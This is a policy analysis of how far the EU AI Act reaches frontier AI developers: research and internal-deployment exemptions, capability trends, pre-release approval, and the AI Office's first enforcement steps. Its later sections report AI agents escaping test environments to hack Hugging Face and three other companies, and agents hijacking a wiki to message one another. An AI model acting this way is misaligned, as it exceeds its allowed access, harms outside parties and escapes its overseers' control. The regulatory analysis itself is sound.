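The case against supervising models only after release is strongest for models whose weights the developer publishes. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Anyone can copy the files and train the safeguards away. The Commission could order the developer to recall the model under Article 93, but the developer could not retrieve the copies. The Code acknowledges this problem only indirectly. It lists initially withholding the weights as one example of a safeguard and leaves the choice to the provider.

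Most of the leading American developers run their strongest models on servers they control, directly or through a cloud company, so they can withdraw a model within hours. That stops further use, but criminals keep the data they have already stolen, and a terrorist group keeps the instructions for a pathogen. Supervision after release depends on learning from early, limited failures. The Code gives developers only two days to file a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five on a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines help with hacking, where small incidents will probably precede large ones, but much less with biological weapons, where the first incident could itself be catastrophic.

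### How far capabilities move during a procedure

A second objection is that models improve faster than regulators can act. One rough measure of that improvement is the 50% time horizon, which the evaluator METR defines in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model should succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that rate holds, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months.

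| Procedure | Length | Growth in the frontier time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's minimum time to comment on a restriction | 10 working days | 1.1 times |
| Longest permitted delay of a Model Report | 15 business days | 1.1 times |
| US government review before release | Up to 30 days | 1.2 times |
| First formal requests (24 August) to 6 December 2026 | 104 days | 1.9 times |
| Interval between routine Model Report updates | 6 months | 3.2 times |
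| A contested case | 2 years | About 100 times |

The 104 days since the first requests thus cover roughly one doubling. A two-year case, which would not be unusually long by EU standards, would cover between six and seven. The short steps in the AI Office's procedure are quick enough to keep up with development, but a full case is not. By the time it ended, most customers would have moved to a newer model. The decision could still punish the developer, and it could improve later models if it concerned how the company tests, but it would come too late to reduce the risk from the model that prompted it.

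The doubling time is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change would put the two-year figure between about 67 and 170. The time horizons were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

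But a hundredfold longer horizon does not mean a hundredfold greater danger. METR measures mostly software tasks, and it noted in January that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter (METR, 2026). Equal multiples also do not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

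Models' performance on real work may also lag behind the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the METR trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, Naam's reconstruction of the trend gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours in September, 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons were also growing more slowly. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models also showed weak judgement when METR asked them to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

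METR's trend is probably a better guide to cyber risk than to manipulation or loss of control. Hacking resembles the tasks with checkable results on which models are improving fastest, because an attacker's software either gets into a network or fails. Manipulation and loss of control depend more on judgement in messy situations.

The two-year figure also assumes that the trend will continue. In March, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. It has since added longer ones, but nobody has measured a further hundredfold increase. Progress could slow down or speed up. According to Newsroom America, METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR disclosed in the study that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most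 informative.

The calculation supports fast decisions, whether before or after release, but it does not show that approval before release would work better. Approval also takes time, and a regulator that took a year to assess each model would be judging systems well behind the frontier.

### What an approval would have to test

Approval before marketing is normal for products that can kill people. A company with a new medicine runs clinical trials and submits the results to the European Medicines Agency, which has up to 210 days to assess them, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. The company may not sell the medicine until the Commission authorises it. An aircraft maker needs a type certificate, for which the EU Aviation Safety Agency checks the design against detailed published specifications. In both systems the company has to show that its product meets the requirements,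 and the burden of delay falls on the company rather than the public.

The comparison with drug approval has supporters in Washington. In June 2026, Just Security, a law and policy forum, published an argument for mandatory review. The article cited Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, who had raised the idea of vetting AI models before release "just like an FDA drug".

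Medicines and aircraft are easier to approve because the regulator knows what to test. A medicine treats a stated condition at a stated dose, and an aircraft must withstand known loads and failures. A general-purpose model has no stated use, and its capabilities can change after release through further training or access to new tools. No settled test separates a safe model from a dangerous one. According to a recital in the European Commission's Code, finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge". A licensing authority would therefore have to approve or refuse models on little evidence.

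The Code already requires a release decision on the same thin evidence, which weakens this argument. Licensing would move that decision from the developer to a regulator. A developer loses revenue and may lose ground to competitors if it waits, whereas a regulator would take the blame for a disaster but get little credit for a useful model released on time. Another recital invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, which fits better with a cautious outside authority than with a developer judging its own product.

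Approval can also become a formality. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the assessment to Boeing itself. Two crashes killed 346 people before regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019. An AI regulator would probably depend on companies even more, because AI companies employ most of the experts and hold nearly all of the data. Approval without real scrutiny could be worse than no approval, since a developer could cite it when something went wrong. However, the 737 MAX is a reason to be wary of delegation, and few people would conclude from it that airliners should not need certification.

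The effect of an approval requirement on competition would depend on how many companies needed approval. Google can afford a department that prepares applications and can sell its existing models while it waits. A smaller developer such as Mistral might depend on one launch, and could lose the customers that launch was meant to win if it had to queue for several months. Few small companies train models above the Act's compute threshold, so the harm would be limited at first. The harm would grow as more models crossed the threshold, unless the Commission raised it.

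### Government access before release in the United States

The US government now has access to some models before release, under an arrangement it describes as voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, provides for government review of up to 30 days, focused on advanced cyber capabilities and other threats to national security, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The order expressly creates no licensing or pre-clearance requirement.

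Events in the same month made it look less voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of the more restricted Mythos 5. The intelligence firm Stratfor reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of vetted organisations. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

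The withdrawal was a measure taken after release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that it followed an apparent tip from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and that the government relied on no formal tests or agreed threshold. Transformer called this the worst version of a licensing regime, partly because it was hard to tell whether the government was motivated by safety or by hostility to Anthropic. Still, the episode shows that a government can get a hosted frontier model off the market very quickly. The Commission has a comparable power on paper, but it would have to follow a more formal procedure.

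The American rules are also secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Allen's (2026) *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* explains that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models the framework covers or what a developer must do to pass. The EU's procedure is slower, but a developer can read the rules and challenge how the Commission applies them.

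The two systems may also interfere with each other. Under the Code, a Model Report must state whether outside input, including from governments, influenced the decision to release the model. But the provider may redact whatever the national security laws that apply to it require. Conner also asks whether the US framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the AI Office could receive a report on a model that American officials have already tested and not learn what they found.

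EU merger law offers a middle course between licensing and the present system. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Commission and wait while it does a first review, normally of 25 working days. If the Commission takes no decision in that time, the merger can go ahead. At the rate METR estimates, the frontier time horizon grows by about a quarter over those five weeks. A similar wait for models whose weights the developer intends to publish would cover the releases on which a later order would have the least effect, and clearing models automatically at the deadline would prevent a long queue. The legislature would have to amend the Act to introduce this wait, and the AI Office would need enough skilled staff to examine a model in five weeks.

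## Which frontier AI activity lies outside the Act's reach?

A waiting period before release would not affect a model that its developer does not release. Nearly all the duties for general-purpose models depend on the developer placing the model on the EU market, and several exclusions exempt other activity from the Act entirely. Some of these gaps matter little for frontier risk. The widest gap covers models that developers already use but have not released.

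### Research and testing before release

The EU AI Act's research exemptions are in Article 2 and in the definition of a general-purpose model. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exemption is narrow, because a model that the developer also sells, or plans to sell, has another purpose. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model, including commercial development, but only until the model reaches the market or enters service.

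The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (Article 3(63), quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). A model in development is therefore not yet legally a general-purpose AI model, however capable it is. Recital 97 is slightly stricter and excludes only models whose "sole purpose" before release is research, development and prototyping.

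The Act does not define scientific research, but recital 25 distinguishes it from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until release. Pistillo (2025) looks for a test in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction (*Internal deployment in the AI Act*). Under REACH, research is scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up production is product-oriented. By analogy, deliberately training a flaw into a model to see whether safety training removes it would be scientific, but improving the training process for the next product or using the company's chips more efficiently would not.

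Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on a huge scale, and EU data protection law counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific. A finding about how models learn may later end up in a product. But a frontier developer would struggle under any of these tests to show that its strongest model has no commercial purpose, so Article 2(8) and the definition matter more in practice than Article 2(6).

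The Commission's July 2025 guidelines seem to support the opposite view. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes them as dating a model's lifecycle from "the start of the large pre-training run", the main run in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), anything the original developer later does to the model, including fine-tuning, belongs to the same lifecycle and never creates a new model. Freshfields, another law firm, links this reading to recitals 114 and 115, which call for risk assessment and cybersecurity throughout the lifecycle.

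The guidelines and the exemptions are compatible if the duties apply only once a model is released, but then also cover its earlier development. Suppose a developer starts training a model in January, tests it in June and releases it in the EU in October. From October, the AI Office can ask whether the developer assessed the model's risks properly in January and June. If the developer cancels the release, the duties never apply.

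The duty to notify the Commission fits this reading less well, because it can arise during training. The drafters evidently expected the Commission to know about some models before release. However, Article 3(3) defines a provider as a body that develops a model and places it on the market, so a developer with no plans to release a model could argue that it has nothing to notify.

The lifecycle reading also narrows the exemption because developers often continue to train models that they already sell. If the updated model is legally the same model, it is already on the market, and the developer can no longer rely on an exemption for activity "prior to" market placement. The full exemption would then cover only models from a new pre-training run.

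On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). If OpenAI pre-trained this model from scratch and used it only for research, it owed the AI Office no Model Report. If it built the model on the same pre-training run as one of its products, the guidelines would treat the model as already on the market. OpenAI knows how it trained the model but does not have to publish that information.

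Publishing the papers probably made no legal difference. Article 2 covers some foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, but that rule does not mention models. The mathematics is harmless, but a model that can do it may also be unusually good at finding flaws in software, and the AI Office would have no right to a report on that ability before release.

### Internal deployment

Once a developer's staff use a new model for ordinary work, such as writing code, reviewing contracts or training the next model, it becomes harder to call the activity research or testing. This internal use can last for months. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and cites an early 2026 estimate by METR that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR more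 recently estimated, a two-month lead means a time horizon about 1.5 times as long.

Safety researchers worry most about the use of AI to do AI research. If models do much of the work of designing and training their successors, capabilities could grow faster than people can check them. A model that automates research may also need access to the company's code, computing power and oversight tools, which might let it weaken the controls on itself. The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and recital 110 of the Act mentions risks from models that train other models.

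The Act never mentions internal deployment. By contrast, California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on frontier AI, explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the "internal use" of their frontier models. Whether the EU Act covers internal deployment depends on provisions written mainly for products. Pistillo examines these provisions in detail and concludes that the question is open.

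The most persuasive argument that the Act applies goes as follows:

1. A developer connects its new model to tools, such as a code editor and a computing cluster, so that the model can carry out tasks. The combination is an AI system, because the Act's definition does not distinguish between internal and external users.
2. The developer gives the system to its staff in the EU, for example in Dublin. Under Article 3(11), "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
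3. Under recital 97, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model that its provider has built into its own system and put into service "should be considered to be placed on the market". The duties for models then apply, including the safety duties in Article 55 if the model has systemic risk.

The last step is essential because the Act would add few duties for the developer if it covered the system but not the model. Most of its duties for systems concern high-risk uses, chatbots and banned practices, and an agent that runs machine-learning experiments usually falls into none of these groups.

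This step is also the easiest to challenge, because it relies on a recital, and a recital cannot override the Act's articles. Article 2(1)(a) covers developers that place systems on the market or put them into service, but for models it mentions only placing them on the market. The omission looks deliberate. Pistillo tentatively suggests that the drafters may have seen no need to mention putting models into service, because a model is of little use until it becomes part of a system.

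Another route is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include a company's own business use. The Commission's guidelines offer some support, because their examples of market placement include a model "used for internal processes". But this reading would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, as Pistillo concedes, and a court might reject it for that reason.

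Under Recital 97, the duties do not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" if no product or service for third parties depends on them and the use does not affect people's rights. A model that sorts a company's own invoices would qualify. It would be hard to argue that no product depends on a model that writes much of the code behind a commercial chatbot or helps train its successor. The recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which suggests the drafters did not intend the exception for frontier models.

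Pistillo also argues that it would be odd for the Act to leave out internal general-purpose models while still applying to internal systems based on narrower and usually less dangerous models. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the duties for systems depend mostly on what people use them for. A hiring tool can harm applicants even if the model behind it is simple, and the legislature may have wanted to regulate that harm first.

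Geography is a bigger obstacle, because the argument requires use "in the Union" and a developer can avoid that by giving access only to staff in the United States. Pistillo considers a case in which an American company runs a research agent at home and shares the results with its European staff. Article 2(1)(c) could cover this, since it applies to foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, but it does not extend to models, so the duties in Article 55 would be difficult to apply. Restricting a model to certain offices is easy, so a developer could probably stay outside the Act if it wanted to.

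The argument that the Act covers internal deployment is therefore reasonably strong where EU staff use a frontier model in their daily work, and weak where the model never leaves the United States. If the developer later releases the model in the EU, the gap is mainly one of timing, because the AI Office can examine earlier internal use, but perhaps only after the most dangerous period has passed.

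The Code of Practice narrows the gap somewhat for companies that have signed it. They commit to assessing systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle and to proceeding with its development, use or release only if they find the risks acceptable. The Model Report must describe how they have used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also describe their development plans, including any help from other AI. The AI Office could learn from a report on a released model that an unreleased one is helping to improve it, but might not learn what the unreleased model can do or how well the company controls it.

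### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that are on the market or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a private contractor or a public body is involved. Recital 24 bases the exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states, and on the special character of defence policy.

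The exclusion covers a wide range of uses, but it applies only to AI systems. If an army plans operations with a commercial chatbot, that use is outside the Act, but a bank's use of the same chatbot is still covered. The developer also keeps its duties for the underlying model, so OpenAI or Anthropic would still be subject to Article 55 after signing a defence contract.

The Act's wording does not exclude a model that a company builds for one defence ministry and never sells elsewhere. But Article 2(3), which excludes purely military AI systems, also protects member states' powers over national security, so a court would probably exclude the model too. The AI Office can require the developer of a commercial model to assess whether it could help criminals hack a power grid, but it has no authority over an intelligence service that uses the model to hack one.

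### Models never offered in the EU

The Act binds foreign developers only if they place a model on the market "in the Union". An American developer that offers a model only at home has no duties under the Act for that model. A criminal in Brazil could use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon, and the AI Office would have no power over the developer.

The Act reaches further for AI systems than for models, because it covers foreign providers and users of systems whose output is used in the EU. The drafters did not extend this rule to models. Article 2 also applies the Act to affected people in the EU, but this does not make a foreign developer a provider on the EU market.

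This gap is narrow as long as the leading developers want to serve the EU market, although a company can also withhold products to gain leverage. The guidelines limit one way of avoiding the rules: if a developer has clearly excluded the EU but another company builds the model into a product sold there, the second company counts as the model's provider. That company may know far less about the model's risks than the original developer does.

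### Older, cheaper and foreign open-weight models

Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This gap is small, but the guidelines may make it larger than it appears. If further training never creates a new model, a developer could claim the later deadline for a version it released in 2026 on an older pre-training run, provided it could show that the original version was on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

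Capable models below the compute threshold are a more lasting problem. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese laboratory released in December 2024, is a useful example. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common estimate multiplies these figures by six:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations

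DeepSeek's V3 was trained with about a third of the compute that would meet the Act's threshold for systemic risk. A month later, R1, a reasoning model built on V3, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. A model like V3 still has the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, but the safety duties apply only if the Commission designates it, which requires someone to notice how capable it is.

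Open-weight models from developers with no EU presence are within the Act's scope, but the AI Office may have little means of enforcing the Act against those developers. Putting the weights on a website for European users to download counts as placing the model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. But if the open-source exemption applies, the developer needs no EU representative, and the AI Office may have no one in the EU to contact.

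The developer of a model above the threshold must appoint a representative. If the developer ignores that duty and has no assets in the EU, the Commission could fine it but might have no practical way to collect the money. An order to withdraw the model would not remove copies that others have made. The authorities would have more influence over European companies that host the model or build products on it, but those companies did not train it and may know little about its risks.

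### Do the summer 2026 incidents fall under the Act?

The research exemption came into question after an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies and that the cases raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from tests.

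Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Scannell added that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent had been put into service.

The Act's text supports Scannell on the escape itself. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose. A developer that loses control of an agent has not supplied it to anyone. Article 2(8) brings "testing in real world conditions" back under the Act, but the Act defines such testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory to see whether it meets the rules. An accidental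 break-in does not fit that definition well.

An unnamed Commission official took a different view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act "becomes enforceable" once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Article 2 contains no such rule, though the comparison is a good argument for having one. Effects on the EU market are part of the definition of systemic risk, which determines what a provider must assess, but they do not make a developer the provider of a model it has not released.

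The Commission has a stronger argument. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report from early December in which people familiar with the matter said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this theory, the escape is evidence that the developer did not properly assess or reduce its model's risks, even if it does not count as a release.

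The risks that a provider must assess under Article 55 include those from a model's development, and the guidelines start the model's lifecycle at pre-training. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code, under which they may continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable. If a developer tested a model skilled at hacking in an environment that the model could leave, the developer would have to explain how it concluded that the risks were acceptable.

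But the theory still depends on a model being on the EU market. If the developer released the escaped model, whether before or after the escape, the Commission can examine how the developer assessed it during development. If the developer never released the model and it came from a separate pre-training run, Article 3(63) leaves it outside the definition of a general-purpose model, and Article 55 does not apply. Voluntary commitments under the Code do not extend the law's scope.

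Timing also makes a fine difficult. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July 2026, when the duties in Article 55 applied but the article on fines did not. EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties, so the Commission would have a stronger case for a fine if it could show that the inadequate assessment continued after 2 August, when the article on fines began to apply.

The requests for information have a firmer legal basis than a fine would, because how a company contains models during tests bears on whether the models it already sells comply with the Act. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the security questions cover whether models run in environments they cannot escape. Even if Scannell is right that the Act does not cover the tests, neither company could easily refuse to answer these questions about its commercial models.

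### What could narrow the gaps

| Gap | Most promising remedy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Research and testing | Guidelines on when testing ends and use begins | They cannot override Article 2(8) |
| Internal deployment | Guidelines for use by EU staff; an amendment for use elsewhere | Developers can keep models out of EU offices |
| Military and national security | National law | The EU treaties reserve national security to member states |
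| Models never offered in the EU | An amendment extending the rule on output to models | Hard to enforce abroad |
| Models from before August 2025 | The deadline of 2 August 2027 | Disputes over which versions count as old |
| Models below the compute threshold | Designation by the Commission | The Commission must first find them |
| Foreign open-weight models | Action involving EU hosts and product makers | Existing copies remain in circulation |

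New guidelines would be the quickest remedy. The Commission could state that a developer places a model on the market when its EU staff use it for ordinary work, and give examples of internal processes that are essential to a product. It could also explain how it treats unreleased versions of models already on sale. Developers would then know what the AI Office expects, although they could contest that interpretation in court.

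A court ruling would carry more authority, and a fine or order based on the summer incidents could lead to one. But the judges might rule only on the facts before them. If the models in question were already on the market, for example, the judgment might not cover models that a developer never releases. A ruling could also take years, and the Commission might lose.

Only an amendment could reliably cover a frontier model that an American company uses only internally. The Digital Omnibus changed other parts of Article 2 in July 2026 but left the two research exemptions unchanged. A future amendment could copy the reference to internal use in California's law and apply it to any company that already sells a model with systemic risk in the EU. The company would then also have to report on its strongest internal models, wherever it runs them, and could avoid this duty only by leaving the EU market.

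## What has the AI Office done with frontier developers so far?

For a year before August 2026, frontier developers had duties under the Act, but the AI Office could not compel them to do anything, so it relied on informal contact. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler calls its approach in that period "very cooperative". He saw it first-hand as the founder of Prighter, which represents model providers in the EU. The Office also chaired a taskforce in which signatories of the Code of Practice discussed how to apply it.

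Cooperation worked better with some companies than with others. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv in an interview that the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some developers for months (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 26 August 2026). Others had ignored its informal questions about copyright. Many had published only a cursory summary of their training data, or none.

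Outsiders can check whether a company has published a training summary, but they cannot tell whether the private safety talks led a developer to run another test or fix a safeguard.

### The negotiations over Mythos

One set of talks did become public. In spring 2026, the Commission was trying to get access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Virkkunen later explained the concern in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. She said that a major software vulnerability can sell for more than €1 million on the grey market, but advanced AI can produce a way to exploit one within minutes or hours, for little more than the price of computing power.

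The Commission could not yet demand access to models when OpenAI offered it in May. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission offering access to a new model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities, as LaCasse reported for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* quotes the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that Anthropic had by then met EU officials four or five times without making a similar offer. The Commission still called those exchanges constructive.

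Anthropic agreed in June to share Mythos with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, after the EU had sought access for months, according to The Next Web. Agence Europe reported that month that Virkkunen had said access to models, where necessary, would "become mandatory" in August. By 10 September, ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to a timeline in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

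The dates suggest that Anthropic changed its position because OpenAI's offer had made it look less cooperative than its main rival, and because waiting until August would have gained it little. Whatever Anthropic's reasons, the Commission depended on the companies' goodwill for months while it worried about a model that already existed.

ENISA's tests also differ from a model evaluation under Article 92. ENISA has no enforcement powers under the Act, and Anthropic offered the access before the Commission could require it. A cybersecurity agency mainly needs to know which European networks a model could break into, so their owners can repair them. The Commission would set the terms of an Article 92 evaluation and use it to enforce the Act. ENISA's findings could give the Commission a reason to start one.

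### Two breaches in one summer

The incidents that now dominate the AI Office's work became public in the last weeks before its powers took effect. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack that an autonomous AI agent had carried out "end to end". It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had suspected a frontier laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, DW reports. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Delangue said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

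Bastians and Herbosch (2026) recount in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the models had escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to Küsters in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, technical details presented at the Black Hat security conference in August showed that many instances of the models had shared ways to break in, whereas early accounts had suggested a single rogue agent.

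On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies, also during cybersecurity tests.

### Who told Brussels?

Accounts differ on how the EU found out. The MEP Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post. But on 31 July a Commission official told reporters that both providers had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public", according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The official added that the companies would supply more information and that the Commission would consider following up more formally.

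The officials' account is stronger because they were describing messages to their own institution, and later reporting supports them on OpenAI. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, from 18 September, states that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, and Bastians and Herbosch also write that OpenAI told the Office. However, the Commission had a reason to appear well informed two days before its new powers began.

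Benifei may still have been partly right. Hugging Face described the attack publicly five days before OpenAI identified itself, so officials could have learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's post and then heard from OpenAI that its models were behind it. The Commission has not published the date of OpenAI's report, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

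Two further cases, both uncovered by outside researchers, came to light in September. In the first, OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki from Graz, Austria, and used it for two months to message one another, producing about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. Two days later, Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report but would not say when it had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Reuters had found that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything publicly.

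A delay of weeks may not have broken any rule, though it looks bad. The Code gives signatories five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The agents stole nothing from the wiki, and nobody has shown measurable damage. The Code sets no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behaviour that causes no harm. The reporting template that the Commission published with guidance in November 2025 applies to serious incidents.

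Euractiv reported on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case, which contradicts Regnier's account. Regnier's confirmation is more reliable because it was an on-the-record statement for the institution that received the document. Both statements could be true if Euractiv meant that OpenAI filed nothing until the story was about to break.

The second case concerned RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Researchers wrote on 11 September that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, but said it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

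| Incident | How the public learned of it | What the Commission is known to have received |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models breach Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | Notice from OpenAI before its announcement, and a report; dates not public |
| Anthropic models enter three companies' systems | Anthropic on 30 July | Notice from Anthropic before its announcement; no formal report publicly confirmed |
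| OpenAI agents use a German-language wiki | Outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | A report; date not public |
| OpenAI agents target RubyGems | Outside researchers on 11 September | No formal report as of 18 September |

Euractiv infers from this record that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since Hugging Face was the most serious of its known cases. That is plausible, but OpenAI might also have concluded that the Act did not cover some of the cases at all. Küsters and Bastians and Herbosch disagree about whether it covers even the Hugging Face case.

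### The requests of 24 August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after its new powers took effect. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

The Commission sent two sets of questions. The broader set, on copyright and transparency, went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required form on their training data or had not answered its informal questions. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their safety duties under Article 55. The Commission has not said how many companies received these additional questions.

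Virkkunen described the safety questions in general terms. The Commission wanted to know:

- how developers protect their models, both online and physically, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The first question covers an unusual kind of theft, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control. All three questions concern a company's practices more than a particular model's abilities. A developer could answer much of this by sending its existing policies. The answers would be more useful if the AI Office had also asked for evidence that staff follow those policies, such as access logs or evaluators' contracts. It may have done so, but the Commission has not published the letters.

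It is less clear which companies received the safety questions. Virkkunen would not name them, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked. Virkkunen said that not every provider had received a request, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. Cornelißen cites a similar report from Agence Europe that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. According to Constantin, however, Virkkunen said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

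These statements are compatible, since a company can build an advanced model and still avoid informal talks. But they don't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first companies to receive formal requests. Both were talking to the Commission at the time about their summer incidents, and by mid-September the Commission still had not said whether either had received one. If neither had, the AI Office first used its powers on the companies it knew least about, while the companies with the best-known incidents continued to answer voluntarily. That would have been sensible if the voluntary answers had been good, but the Office later found them insufficient.

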